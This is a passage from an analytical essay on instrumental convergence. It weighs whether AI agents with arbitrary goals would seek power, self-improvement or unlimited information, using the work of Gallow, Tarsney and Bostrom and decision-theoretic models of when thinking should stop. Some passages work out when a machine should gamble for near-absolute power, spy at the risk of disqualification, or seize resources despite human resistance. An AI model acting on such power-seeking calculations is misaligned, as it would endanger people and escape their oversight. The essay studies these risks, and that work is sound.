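Gallow also gives a mathematical argument. He imagines drawing a machine's desires at random, so that we expect no possible history of the world to satisfy them better than any other, and learning how well the machine likes some histories tells us nothing about the rest. He proves that, given any two courses of action, the machine is equally likely to prefer either. When there are more than two, and the desires come from a normal distribution, it is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. He also finds a bias towards actions that allow more choices later and, in many decisions, towards keeping its present desires, but none towards cognitive enhancement. If anything, he thinks enhancement leaves more to chance, since the machine won't know what it will choose once it is smarter.

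In 2023, Gallow posted a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?* on the forum LessWrong, and one reader objected that none of its models contained any action resembling self-improvement. The reader proposed a model in which an agent has a million steps to change a world made up of 1,000 numbers. Ordinary actions make small changes, while others improve the agent's intelligence or technology so that it can make larger changes or predict their effects more precisely. The reader thought that most agents with random goals would make these improvements early.

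Gallow answered that he had set out to prove things about every decision rather than about one model, and that two of his biases have opposite effects here. More plans would begin with an improvement if it opened up more choices, but those plans would also leave more to chance. He didn't know which bias would be stronger. The reader then removed both biases from the model by supposing that an ordinary action moves a number up or down by 0.01 and an amplified one by 0.1, with the same number of actions available either way. The reader also explained that the theorem about pairs of plans didn't settle the matter, because any two complete plans may be equally likely to be preferred even when nearly all the best plans begin with the same step.

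The dispute depends on how we assume agents' preferences are distributed, as a small version of the model shows. Suppose an agent has three steps in which to change a number that starts at zero. It can begin by moving the number up, moving it down or improving its technology, and it then makes two more moves, each up or down. That gives 12 plans, of which four begin with the improvement. If we draw the value the agent places on each of the 12 resulting histories independently from the same distribution, each plan is equally likely to be the best. The agent then improves first with probability 4/12, or one third, the same as if it had picked one of the three first actions uniformly at random. Suppose instead that half of all agents want the number as high as possible and the other half want it as low as possible. They can move the number at most 0.03 without the improvement but 0.2 with it,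 so they all improve first.

The reader's conclusion therefore depends on agents having goals that treat similar outcomes similarly. Other readers of *Instrumental Convergence?* criticized its assumptions on this point, arguing that an agent that likes one possible world will probably like another that shares most of its features. This criticism is serious because someone who would be delighted with 1,000 paperclips is unlikely to hate having 1,001, and assuming that the two preferences are unrelated makes an all-purpose improvement much less useful.

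Another reason Gallow's theorems have little bearing on thinking is that his machine, like the agent in Good's proof, is ideally rational from the start, so better reasoning could not help it to choose. The reader likewise noted that a model of improving intelligence would need an agent with limited abilities. So Gallow's failure to find a bias towards cognitive enhancement is only weak evidence that there isn't one. This criticism doesn't affect his general argument about having and pursuing, which doesn't depend on the theorems.

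The reader's model does not answer the objection from cost either, because it assumes the improvement takes only one step in a million. Suppose the improvement took k steps, and the agent wanted to make one number as large as possible. It would reach 0.1 × (1,000,000 − k) with the improvement and 0.01 × 1,000,000 without it, so the improvement would be worth making if it took fewer than 900,000 steps. If the improvement made each move only 1 per cent larger, it would be worth making only if it took no more than about 9,900 steps. Such an agent would therefore make a large improvement even if it used up most of its steps, but would turn down many small ones.

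### Paying for a stronger position

Gallow also objects to results that leave out cost. If power means the ability to pursue your ends effectively without incurring costs, then of course it is valuable to have. But birthday candles that cost nothing are also valuable to have, and nobody concludes that superintelligent machines will carry them. This objection might seem to apply to Tarsney's theorems about random agents, where one position is stronger than another if it leaves open a larger set of lotteries.

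Tarsney answers that the theorems also imply something about what agents will pay. He imagines an agent that can either settle for a weaker position or try for a stronger one, at the risk of ending up with an outcome it dislikes. If the probability of the bad outcome is p, the agent should try when

p < (V(strong) − V(weak)) / (V(strong) − V(bad))

Suppose the chess robot could learn for certain whether its opponent has studied the sharp opening, but only by spying, and the organisers would disqualify it with no wins if they caught it. It expects 6 wins with the information and 5 without it, so it should spy if the chance of being caught is below one in six. The report of a single 80 per cent scout would raise its expected wins to only 5.5, so it should accept a risk of at most one in eleven to get that report.

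Every agent that cares about anything will take some risk to reach a stronger position if the lotteries available there surround those available in the weaker one. If the stronger position only adds some lotteries, some agents will take a risk to reach it and others won't, but none would take a risk to move to the weaker one. Information often only adds lotteries in this way. For example, an agent that wanted neither the apple nor the pear would give up nothing to look inside the boxes.

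This is a good answer to the charge of triviality, since nobody needs to make a sacrifice for something they can get without one. It is a much weaker answer to the objection from cost, because it leaves the second premise unchallenged and sets no minimum on how much agents will sacrifice. If the stronger position raised the robot's expected wins from 5 to 5.001, the robot would still take a risk to reach it, but only one of about one in 5,000.

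The reply is stronger when the gain is enormous. Tarsney argues that absolute or nearly absolute power would tempt most expected-utility maximisers, unless they could already expect very good results without it or "the costs of power-seeking are very high". In a world with many powerful rivals, where seeking power is risky and closes off other attractive options, he thinks convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting what agents will do. He would most like to know how likely a random agent is to seek power when its chance of success is limited and failure would have serious consequences. He writes that answering this would require well-motivated assumptions about how the agent got its goals and what costs and risks it would face.

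## How a rational agent decides when to stop thinking

When a rational agent stops thinking depends on how much time or other resources each further step takes and how quickly the gains shrink. The easiest case to work out is estimating a quantity from repeated measurements, because an exact formula describes how quickly an average becomes more accurate with more measurements.

### A model with an exact stopping point

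Suppose a machine must cut a rod to fit a gap. Each measurement of the gap has a random error with standard deviation σ, and the errors are independent. If the machine averages n measurements, the expected squared error of the average is σ²/n. Let a cut that is off by an amount e cost the machine S × e², where S stands for the stakes, and let each measurement cost c. The machine can then expect

total cost = Sσ²/n + cn

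The first term falls as the machine takes more measurements, and the second rises. The total is lowest where its slope, −Sσ²/n² + c, is zero, which gives

best n = σ√(S/c)

At this number the two terms are equal, and the total cost is 2σ√(Sc).

With σ = 1, c = 1 and S = 10,000, the machine should take 100 measurements. It spends 100 on measuring and expects to lose another 100 from the error that remains. The hundredth measurement is just worth taking because it reduces the expected loss by 1.01, which is slightly more than c. The next would reduce it by only 0.99. The machine could halve its typical error by taking 400 measurements, but it would spend 300 more to reduce its expected loss by 75.

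The number of measurements the machine should take grows only with the square root of the stakes. If each measurement used a quarter of the resources, the machine should take twice as many. It would keep measuring forever only if measurements used no resources at all.

This machine can choose n before it starts, because the results of its early measurements don't affect how much the later ones are worth. In most thinking, they do. A chess program that finds that a move loses its queen, for example, has little reason to analyse that move further, so it does better to decide after each step whether to continue and what to analyse next.

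### Choosing what to think about next

Metareasoning is reasoning about what to reason about and how much. An agent needs it because the computations that might be useful far outnumber those it can carry out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* gives an example from the philosopher Christopher Cherniak. Someone with 140 independent beliefs would have to check about 1.4 × 10⁴² combinations of them to be sure they were consistent, which would take a very fast supercomputer 20 billion years. Even Omohundro's self-improving machine would have to choose where to look for its own irrationalities.

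I. J. Good suggested in 1968 that a chess program could choose which lines to search by how much each search was likely to improve its move. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this idea into a general theory in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991) and related papers. The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the agent's decision, minus the cost. *Learning to select computations* (2017) presents their definition as including the gains and costs of any later computations, assuming the agent chooses those in the best way. The agent performs the computation with the highest value, updates its beliefs and repeats. It acts when no computation has a positive value.

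A computation can improve a decision only if it might change which action the agent chooses. To estimate the benefit, the agent considers how likely the computation is to make it switch actions and how much better the new action would be. The benefit can depend on actions that the computation provides no information about. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) gives an example in which action A is worth either −1.5 or 1.5 and action B is worth either 0.25 or 1.75, with each action's two values equally likely. The agent can learn the exact value of either action at a cost of 0.2, and it already knows the value of a third action, C.

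If C is worth 0, the agent should examine A first, for an expected net gain of 0.05, compared with about 0.01 for B first. If C is worth 1, it should examine B first, for a gain of 0.20 compared with 0.14. When C is a good fallback, it is more useful to find out whether B is one of the agent's worse options. No fixed ranking of "interesting" questions would give the right order in both cases.

### Why looking one step ahead stops too early

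To calculate the value of a computation exactly, an agent has to consider every sequence of computations that might follow. A common shortcut is to assume that the next computation will be the last. This can make the agent stop thinking too soon.

Suppose the chess robot can consult any number of independent scouts, each 80 per cent reliable, but each report reduces its expected wins by 0.05. The first scout reports that the opponent has studied the sharp opening, so the robot is 80 per cent sure of this and plans to play the quiet one. If a second scout disagreed, the odds would return to even, and the robot would still play the quiet opening. The second report therefore can't change its choice, and a robot that looked only one step ahead would refuse it however small that reduction was.

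But if a third scout disagreed with the first as well, the robot would be 80 per cent sure that the opponent hadn't studied, and the sharp opening would give it six expected wins instead of five. There is a 16 per cent chance that both scouts disagree with the first, so the extra reports add 0.16 expected wins. The robot needs the third report only if the second disagrees with the first, which happens 32 per cent of the time. The plan therefore uses up 1.32 × 0.05 ≈ 0.07 expected wins, so it is clearly worth following.

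| How the robot decides when to stop | Expected wins, after costs |
|---|---|
| Consults nobody | 5.00 |
| Consults one scout | 5.45 |
| Consults five scouts, the best fixed number | 5.61 |
| Looks one step ahead after each report | 5.60 |
| Allows for every possible later report | 5.72 |

The best rule is to keep ordering reports until "not studied" leads by three or "studied" leads by two, which takes 3.8 reports on average. Looking one step ahead does slightly worse than ordering five reports in advance, even though it lets the robot respond to each report.

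Hay and colleagues prove that the shortcut errs in only one direction. Whenever looking one step ahead favours another computation, the best policy favours one too. An agent that uses the shortcut may therefore think too little, but it never thinks for longer than it should. They also prove a limit on the best policy:

expected number of computations ≤ value of perfect information / cost of one computation

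The robot's limit is 1/0.05 = 20 reports, far more than the 3.8 it uses. This is a general form of the objection from cost.

The limit applies only to the average, and some problems have no maximum number of computations after which the agent must stop. Whenever the robot's reports are evenly split, there is a 32 per cent chance that the next two will cancel out. The chance that this happens five times in a row is about one in 300, and the chance that the robot never stops is zero. An unlucky robot could spend more than one win on reports, which is more than perfect information was worth at the start, and still be right to order another, because it can't recover what it has already spent.

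In other problems, there is a firm maximum on the number of simulations an agent should run. Suppose an agent is comparing an option whose chance of success it knows with one whose chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Success is worth 1, and each simulation of the unknown option reduces the agent's payoff by c. Hay and colleagues show that the agent should never run more than 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, which is 247 when c is 0.001.

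### Computation with a price

*I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011) includes the cost of thinking in decision theory. The agent chooses an algorithm instead of an action. Its utility depends on what the algorithm leads it to do and on the algorithm's complexity, which can stand for running time, memory or the difficulty of finding the algorithm. The agent may also be unsure how long an algorithm will run and whether its answers are right. To allow for this, Halpern and Pass include logically impossible states of the world, such as one in which a certain prime number isn't prime.

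In their main example, someone without a computer must decide whether a number is prime. A correct answer wins $1,000, a wrong one loses $1,000, and passing earns $1. If the number is equally likely to be prime or not, a guess is worth nothing on average, so anyone without an affordable test should pass. A quick and reliable test would be worth $999 to them. But fewer than 4 per cent of the numbers below 2⁴⁰ are prime, so if the number is picked at random from that range, answering "not prime" without calculating is worth about $925 on average. The same test is then worth only about $75. An agent therefore gains less from better reasoning when a crude rule already works well.

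Their framework also covers information that is useful only because it saves thinking. Suppose a safe with a 40-digit binary combination holds a secret worth $1,000,000, and an agent has time to try 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. The chance of opening the safe is about one in a million, so the attempt is worth roughly $1. If the agent learns the first 20 digits, it still knows nothing more about the secret itself, but it has only 2²⁰ combinations left to try and is certain to open the safe. The digits are therefore worth almost $1,000,000.

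The value of a lasting improvement to the reasoner, such as a faster computer, is the difference between the best expected result with it and the best without it. In the rod example, if a new instrument halves the cost of each measurement from 1 to 0.5, the machine should take about 141 measurements instead of 100. It then spends less on measuring, despite measuring more, and its total cost falls from 200 to about 141. It should therefore pay up to 59 for the instrument, even if it will cut only one rod.

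An agent that stops thinking at the right time can still ignore good evidence. In one example, two robots follow the best rule for consulting scouts, but one has already heard a "studied" report. Both then hear a "studied" report, with four "not studied" reports available after it. The first robot now has a lead of two for "studied", so it stops listening and plays the quiet opening. The second hears all the reports and plays the sharp one. Halpern and Pass offer this as an explanation of why people with slightly different starting opinions can reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

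### Why an agent may choose to learn nothing

The robot's scouts offer one kind of report at one price. An agent with a library or the internet has far more choice about what to learn, and in how much detail. Economists call the study of this choice rational inattention. *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003) founded the field by supposing that an agent's actions can respond to what it observes only through a channel of limited capacity. *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) reports that the standard model now replaces this fixed limit with a penalty proportional to the amount of information the agent takes in.

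The usual measure of that amount comes from information theory. The entropy of a set of probabilities is

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

and measures uncertainty in bits. Even odds have an entropy of 1 bit, while odds of 80 to 20 have an entropy of 0.72. The mutual information between a report and the state of the world is the entropy of the agent's beliefs before the report minus the average entropy afterwards. An 80 per cent scout's report, starting from even odds, therefore carries 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits. The agent may choose any kind of report, and it maximises

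expected utility − λ × mutual information

where λ is the price of a bit.

Suppose the price is one win per bit. A perfect report on the opponent then costs the robot one win and is worth one win, so it gains nothing. The 80 per cent scout's report is worth 0.5 wins and costs 0.28, a net gain of 0.22. The robot can do slightly better by choosing its own kind of report. The best one has two possible results, one encouraging and one discouraging. If p and q are the probabilities that the opponent hasn't studied after each of them, the theory requires that

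p/q = 2² and (1 − p)/(1 − q) = 2⁻³

because the sharp opening wins two more games than the quiet one if the opponent hasn't studied, and three fewer if the opponent has. The solution is p = 28/31, or about 90 per cent, and q = 7/31, or about 23 per cent. This report is worth 0.61 wins and costs 0.36, a net gain of about 0.26.

These two probabilities also determine when a report could be worth getting. If the robot initially puts the chance that the opponent hasn't studied below 23 per cent or above 90 per cent, no report would gain it more wins than getting the report would lose. For example, if it puts that chance at 10 per cent, a perfect report would gain it 0.2 wins but getting it would lose 0.47.

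The same rule can lead an agent to study one matter carefully and ignore another. Maćkowiak and colleagues describe a manager who must set a price without knowing the state of the market. Suppose the loss from a wrong price is r times the squared error. The manager studies the market until the remaining variance in their estimate of the right price falls to a floor of λ/(2r), with λ now measured per natural unit of information (about 1.44 bits). If r = 1 and λ = 2, the floor is 1. A manager who starts with a variance of 9 would study until it fell to 1, while one who starts with a variance of 0.5 would learn nothing.

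This model fits best where an agent makes similar decisions repeatedly and has plenty of information to choose from. It doesn't fit someone prospecting for oil, who may have to drill a whole test well to learn anything, and may decide to go without the information instead.

### When a little information is worth almost nothing

In 1984 the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed that something similar can happen even when an agent can buy information in any quantity. Under certain conditions, the first small amount is worth almost nothing, and further amounts are worth more, at least for a while.

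Suppose an agent must estimate a quantity that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and loses S times the squared error. It can get a report that is right with probability ½ + θ, where θ runs from 0 for a useless report to ½ for a perfect one. Without the report, its best estimate is ½ and its expected loss is S/4. With the report, its best estimate is ½ + θ or ½ − θ, depending on the report, and its expected loss is S(¼ − θ²). The report is therefore worth Sθ², so doubling θ quadruples its value.

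If the report costs kθ, a slightly informative one is always worth less than it costs, because θ² is much smaller than θ when θ is small. Take k = 1 and S = 3. A report with θ = 0.1 is worth 0.03 and costs 0.10, but a perfect report is worth 0.75 and costs 0.50, so the agent should buy the perfect one. If S is 1, the perfect report is worth 0.25 and still costs 0.50, and every weaker report also loses money, so the agent should buy nothing. When the cost is proportional to θ, a moderately informative report is never the best choice.

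In *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, Chade and Schlee (2001) explain which conditions produce this result. As the information becomes weaker, the agent's best action after every possible report must approach the single action it would take with no information. The probability of each report must also change smoothly with the amount of information. A slight hint then changes the agent's beliefs and action only slightly, and a small change to an action that was already about right gains almost nothing.

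Both conditions can fail:

- An agent that is indifferent between two very different actions can gain from even a slight hint. If the chess robot thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the opponent hasn't studied, both openings give it five expected wins, and any hint will break the tie.
- A small amount of information might mean a small chance of learning everything. A source with a 1 per cent chance of revealing the truth is worth 1 per cent of perfect information, so the value rises steadily from the start.

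The rod example also avoids the problem, because each measurement is worth less than the one before. Chade and Schlee note that many economic models avoid it in the same way, by measuring information as a number of independent observations. But they also mention a simple case in which each further observation is worth more than the last, and conclude that the problem is hard to rule out in general. Changing the units doesn't remove it, since the cost changes with them. The choice of measure still matters, though. In *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, Whitmeyer (2024) found that returns to information never increase under one natural measure of quantity, but almost always increase over some range under another.

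De Lara and Gilotte, in *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, found a condition under which the first small amount of information from a source is worth almost nothing to any agent. The condition depends only on the source and not on what the agent wants, so agents with very different final goals would all have reason not to acquire just a little information from a source that meets it.

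This result weakens the no-limit claim's step from usefulness to pursuit, because an agent that would benefit greatly from a lot of information may rationally buy none. But it also means that an agent may reach its stopping point abruptly. In the example with k = 1, an agent with stakes of 1.9 buys nothing and one with stakes of 2.1 buys a perfect report. A machine that had ignored a subject might therefore start to study it intensively if information became slightly easier to get. Its learning would still have a limit, since a perfect report leaves nothing more to learn about that question.

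### Deciding how much to think about how much to think

All these rules require the agent to estimate the value of another step of thinking, which takes time it could spend on the problem itself. Horvitz and Breese, in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, treat how to divide resources between the estimate and the problem as a separate decision. But that decision also requires calculation, and so on without end. Omohundro was right that acting eventually becomes the better choice, but the agent still has to recognise when it has reached that point.

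Halpern and Pass do not resolve the regress. *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) acknowledges that their theory counts the computation an agent uses to run an algorithm, but not the computation it uses to work out which algorithm is best. If the agent could choose after seeing the number it must test for primality, the best algorithm would be one that immediately printed the right answer. Running it would take almost no computation, because the agent would have done all the thinking while choosing it. Halpern and Pass can avoid this by having the agent choose before it sees the number, or by assuming the agent is unsure which algorithms are good. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) adds that a real agent usually won't know in advance how long a computation will take.

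In the rod example, the regress does little harm because choosing the number of measurements precisely gains little. If the machine takes r times the best number, its total cost is (r + 1/r)/2 times the minimum. Taking 50 or 200 measurements instead of 100 raises the cost from 200 to 250, while taking 110 raises it by less than 1. A machine that knows the best number to within a factor of two should therefore spend at most 50 on finding it more exactly. How it spends that 50 matters even less, so after a level or two the machine can guess.

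But if the machine underestimates the stakes by a factor of 10,000, it will take one measurement instead of 100, and its expected loss will be about 10,000 instead of 200. When the best choice is either nothing or a perfect report, even a small misjudgement can lead an agent to the wrong extreme, although the two extremes are almost equally good near the point where the best choice switches.

Real programs mostly rely on rough rules. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that finding the best possible sequence of computations is intractable, but that some metareasoning can still do better than none or than an attempt at perfection. Hay and colleagues tested such a rule by modifying Pachi, a strong program for the board game Go, to stop simulating games once its estimate of the value of another simulation fell below a fixed threshold. It saved the unused simulations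 for later moves. They found a good threshold by running trial games at different settings. When allotted 10,000 simulations per move on a small board, the modified program won 64 per cent of its games against a version with the usual search method. Some of this advantage came from choosing better which moves to simulate, but the learned stopping rule and the saved simulations also made a substantial difference.

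Maćkowiak and colleagues defend rational inattention along similar lines, without supposing that people solve the equations each time they decide what to notice. A manager who reads hundreds of job applications can work out once which details matter, or learn it from experience, and then follow the same routine with little extra effort. They doubt that the theory describes new and sudden decisions as accurately, such as what to look at when the car in front bursts a tyre and spins out of control.

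A machine that improves its own thinking can also make its routines outdated. Suppose the rod-cutting machine has learned to take 100 measurements, and then finds a way to reduce the cost of each one to a hundredth of what it was. If it still takes 100 measurements, its total cost falls from 200 to 101. If it works out a new rule, it will take 1,000 measurements and its total cost will fall to 20.

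## Whether high stakes make accuracy worth any price

A machine that cuts a rod for a spacecraft ought to measure more carefully than one that cuts a rod for a curtain. This suggests a reply to the objection from cost:

1. The gain from a more accurate decision grows in proportion to what is at stake.
2. The cost of the extra accuracy does not depend on the stakes.
3. So when the stakes are large enough, the cost hardly matters, and the agent should keep making its decision more accurate.

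The first premise is nearly true by definition. If ten times as much depends on a decision, the same reduction in the chance of a mistake is worth ten times as much. The second premise is true of only some decisions. And even when the effort of further thinking hardly matters, it may still be enough to make the agent stop.

### The largest stakes

The reply looks strongest in Bostrom's special case, where an agent with fairly unbounded goals could become the first superintelligence. Suppose a machine wants as many paperclips as possible. With its present mind, it is sure to make a million. If it tries to improve its mind, it will make a trillion if it succeeds and none if it fails. By Tarsney's rule for risky attempts to reach a stronger position, it should try if the chance of failure is below

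(10¹² − 10⁶) / 10¹² = 0.999999

This machine should therefore give up a million certain paperclips for a one in 500,000 chance of success.

Tarsney explains why agents with many different goals would want absolute power, which he defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position can be better for an agent that maximises expected utility, because the agent can choose the outcome it likes best. He thinks nobody is likely to have absolute power in practice, but nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, since small changes in the available probabilities make only small changes in expected utility. Instrumental convergence is therefore more predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power than for others, whose options often can't be ranked by how much power they give.

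How much an agent would sacrifice for absolute power still depends on what it can expect without it. Tarsney distinguishes "easy to please" agents, which find most outcomes nearly as good as the best, from "hard to please" agents, which find most outcomes nearly as bad as the worst. On a scale where the worst outcome is worth 0 and the best 1, an easily pleased agent that already expects 0.95 should accept at most a 5 per cent risk of the worst outcome in exchange for absolute power. A hard-to-please agent that expects only 0.05 should accept up to a 95 per cent risk.

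Bostrom also limits his claim. If competitors have already taken the available resources, an agent that starts late may have nothing left to gain. He notes that even a superintelligence without rivals might leave a technology undeveloped if developing it would take more resources than its expected use justified.

### How quickly the stopping point rises

In the rod example, S was the loss from a cut that is off by one unit, and the best number of measurements was σ√(S/c). With σ and c both equal to 1, raising S from 10,000 to 100 million raises the best number from 100 to 10,000. The machine then spends a hundred times as much on measuring, but this is only 0.01 per cent of S instead of 1 per cent. The reply is right that the cost becomes small relative to the stakes. But the machine still stops after 10,000 measurements, because another one would be worth less than it costs.

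Stakes have much less effect when the agent only has to choose among a few options. A rod can always be a little closer to the right length, but once the chess robot is almost sure which opening is better, it has little left to gain. Suppose a wrong choice loses S, and the chance of a wrong choice after n reports is e^(−ρn), where ρ is larger for more informative reports. The agent's expected loss, including the cost of the reports, is

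S × e^(−ρn) + cn

which is lowest when

best n = (1/ρ) × ln(ρS/c)

A thousandfold rise in the stakes adds only ln(1,000)/ρ, or about 6.9/ρ, to the best number of reports. If each scout is right 80 per cent of the time, each further report multiplies the chance of a wrong majority by roughly 0.8. This makes ρ about 0.22, so the thousandfold rise adds about 31 reports.

The table assumes that each measurement or report costs 1 and that the scouts' question has two possible answers, equally likely at first. The numbers of scouts are based on the exact chance of a wrong majority, which is somewhat lower than e^(−ρn), so the agent needs about ten fewer scouts than the formula suggests.

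| Stakes, S | Best number of measurements | Spending on measurements, as a share of S | Best number of scouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 25 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 0.1% | 43 |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 0.01% | 63 |
| 10 billion | 100,000 | 0.001% | 83 |

The economists Moscarini and Smith proved a general result of this kind in *The Law of Large Demand for Information* (2002). In their model, an agent has a finite number of options, and the world is in one of a finite number of states. The agent decides in advance how many independent observations to buy at a fixed price each. As the number of observations n grows, the gap between the agent's expected payoff and its expected payoff with perfect information shrinks in proportion to rⁿ/√n. Here r is a number between 0 and 1 that is lower for more informative sources, and it corresponds to e^(−ρ). By their definition, r is 0.8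 for an 80 per cent scout and 0.6 for a 90 per cent scout.

When the price is low, the best number of observations is therefore roughly the logarithm of the price divided by the logarithm of r. Multiplying all the payoffs by 1,000 has the same effect as dividing the price by 1,000, so the result also applies when the stakes rise. Moscarini and Smith mention tests of new aircraft and the final phase of drug trials as cases where an observation costs very little compared with what is at stake. The best number of observations is finite at any positive price, though it grows without limit as the price approaches zero.

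They also found that when the price is low, agents should buy fewer observations from a better source. With scouts who are right 90 per cent of the time, a thousandfold rise in the stakes adds about 14 reports instead of 31. A machine that learns more from each observation might gather fewer of them, even when the stakes are high.

Another of their results strengthens the case for convergence. Blackwell's theorem left many pairs of sources unranked because agents could disagree about which was better. Moscarini and Smith showed that if two sources have different values of r, every agent, whatever its goals and prior beliefs, prefers the one with the lower r once the samples are large enough. The size required depends on the agent. When there are more than two possible states, r depends on the two that are hardest to tell apart. A hospital planning a very large number of tests to distinguish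 ten diseases should therefore choose the kind of test that best separates the two most similar ones. High stakes make agents' preferences among sources more alike, even though they lead agents to take few additional observations.

### When the cost rises with the stakes

The second premise fails when thinking uses up the same resources that the goal needs, a case that Omohundro's resource balance principle covers.

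Suppose a machine has 10,000 tonnes of metal, which it can turn into computers or paperclips. After n rounds of planning, its factories waste a share 1/n of the metal they receive. Each round of planning takes up one tonne of metal as computers. The machine therefore makes

(10,000 − n) × (1 − 1/n)

tonnes of paperclips, which is greatest when n is 100. At that point it has turned 100 tonnes into computers, it wastes 99 tonnes, and it makes 9,801 tonnes of paperclips. Another tonne of computers would save slightly less than a tonne of metal.

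If the machine has 100 million tonnes and all its factories use the same design, a round of planning may still take only one tonne, and the best number of rounds rises to 10,000. But if the machine has to plan separately for each batch of metal, a round takes 10,000 times as much hardware. S and c have then both risen by a factor of 10,000, so S/c is the same and the best number of rounds is still 100. The machine turns 1 per cent of its metal into computers and wastes about 1 per cent of the rest, as it did with the smaller stock.

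High stakes are often spread across many smaller decisions. If an agent has 10 billion at stake on one question, it should consult 83 scouts. If the same total is split across a million questions, with 10,000 at stake on each, it should consult 25 scouts per question, or 25 million in all. It then spends the same share of the stakes on scouts as it would if it faced only one of those questions.

The loss from delay can also grow with the stakes. If production ends on a fixed date, a machine that stops a million factories for an hour to plan loses a million times as much output as a machine that stops one.

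When c rises in proportion to S, each decision gets no more thought than before, but the total amount of thinking can still be enormous. A machine that devotes one per cent of 100 million tonnes to computers has a million tonnes of them. If it could melt them down into paperclips before production ended, it would lose only the time and energy they had used, and it would be right to build more. So a constant S/c gives little comfort to anyone who fears what a machine might do to obtain hardware.

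It also doesn't refute Bostrom's special case. In that case, the agent has modest resources now and hopes to gain vast ones, so it can't lose more than the modest resources it has. The paperclip machine could lose at most a million paperclips by trying to make a trillion. An agent that already controlled enough matter for a trillion paperclips would have much more to lose by diverting that matter into thinking.

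But even an agent with few resources may lose more by delaying when the stakes are higher. Bostrom notes that the universe's accelerating expansion will eventually carry distant matter permanently out of reach. An agent that postponed launching its first probes to plan better might lose some of that matter, and it would lose more if there were more matter to reach.

### The machine that keeps counting its paperclips

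In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes the opposite case, in which the agent gives up nothing by thinking. A machine has the final goal of making exactly one million paperclips. Even after making them, it could count them again, inspect each one, and build more and more computers to look for some obscure way it might have failed. *Paperclips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Bostrom's reason, which is that the machine may always give some probability to "having merely hallucinated" the million paperclips. The post calls this repeated checking the over-verification problem.

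The stakes here are ordinary, and the case is extreme because recounting has no cost. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0, the chance of a miscount is one in a million after the first count, and each recount cuts that chance to a tenth. The first recount is then worth 0.0000009, and each later one is worth a tenth of the one before. With no cost, every recount is worth making, however small the gain. Even a tiny cost gives the machine a point at which to stop. If each recount costs a billionth of the value of success, it should stop after three. If the cost is a million times smaller, it should stop after nine, only six recounts later.

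A recount is also useful only if it can change what the machine does. The agent in Bostrom's earlier example of 32 paperclips can correct a mistake if it finds one. If it could neither make another paperclip nor remove a spare one, discovering a miscount would have no value.

*Paperclips* explains why people rarely behave like this machine. Most of us have several aims, and endlessly checking that we had achieved one would leave fewer resources for the others. We may also value something, such as biodiversity, that the search for resources would destroy. But having several aims doesn't always prevent this behavior. A machine that wanted an Armani suit, a Prada bag and a Rolex watch could acquire all three and then use all the planet's resources to check whether they were fakes.

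The post also corrects Gallow's milk example. After delivering the milk, the machine would have nothing else to do, so it might build computers to confirm the delivery. A deadline would help, because if the goal is to deliver milk within ten minutes, nothing the machine learns after that can affect whether it succeeded. During the ten minutes, however, the machine would still have no other use for spare resources.

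*Paperclips* argues that a repeated goal would also discourage excessive checking. If a machine has to make exactly ten million paperclips every year, seizing the Earth's resources to verify this year's count might provoke human resistance or cause a geological disaster. After thousands of recounts, a miscount would be less likely than resistance or a disaster preventing next year's production. This is a good reason for such a machine not to seize everything, though a weaker one if the machine is powerful enough to overcome any resistance. The machine could still use any spare computers for checking if nobody minds and next year's production doesn't need them.

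Bostrom considers two ways of making such a machine content with less. According to a commentary on the book published by the think tank IEET, he doubts that either would be reliable:

- The goal could allow a range of outcomes, such as any number of paperclips between 800,000 and 1.5 million. The machine still couldn't be quite certain that it had made enough.
- The machine could accept any plan with, say, a 95 per cent chance of success. This gives it permission to stop, but nothing guarantees that the plan it accepts will be one a person would think sensible.

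The commentator found it hard to decide how much weight such far-fetched possibilities deserve. Machines with exactly one goal and unlimited spare hardware may never exist. But the example shows that the objection from cost applies only if the agent's goal gives it some other use for the resources that thinking would take. A modest goal can therefore lead to more checking than an ambitious one. A machine that wants exactly a million paperclips may have no other use for its metal, whereas one that wants as many as possible always does, so it has a reason to limit its computers.

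### What higher stakes can't buy

Some goals limit how high the stakes can be. Tarsney's model has a finite number of possible outcomes, so the difference between the best and the worst is always finite, whereas Bostrom's special case requires fairly unbounded goals. If our paperclip machine wanted only a million paperclips and already had a 99 per cent chance of making them, then to become a superintelligence it should accept at most a 1 per cent chance of total failure, instead of a 99.9999 per cent chance. *Superintelligence 12*, a set of notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book, similarly suggests that aversion to risk, a short time horizon or a goal that takes few resources to achieve should make improving intelligence less valuable relative to working on the goal directly.

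But a limit on utility does not by itself make an agent stop early. The machine that counts its million paperclips has a utility between 0 and 1, yet it may never stop checking, because it gives up nothing by doing so. When an agent stops depends on how much is at stake relative to what it gives up by checking, and a goal that limits the stakes may also leave the agent with little use for its resources.

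Some uncertainty remains however much the agent studies. Suppose the gap for the rod will change slightly with the weather before anyone fits the rod, which adds 0.01 to the expected squared error. With S at 100 million, the expected loss rises by 1 million. The machine should still take 10,000 measurements, which leave an expected loss of only 10,000 from measurement error. Raising the stakes increases the expected loss from the weather, but measuring the gap again won't reduce it. The machine would do better to spend its money on a rod with an adjustable end.

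Shared sources of error have a similar effect. Moscarini and Smith's result requires the observations to be independent given the true state. If there is a 1 per cent chance that all the scouts have relied on the same false rumour, even a million scouts would leave about a 1 per cent chance of a wrong choice. The paperclip machine has this problem when it checks whether it is hallucinating, because a recount with the same faulty senses would give the same result. It would need a different kind of check, which may not exist.

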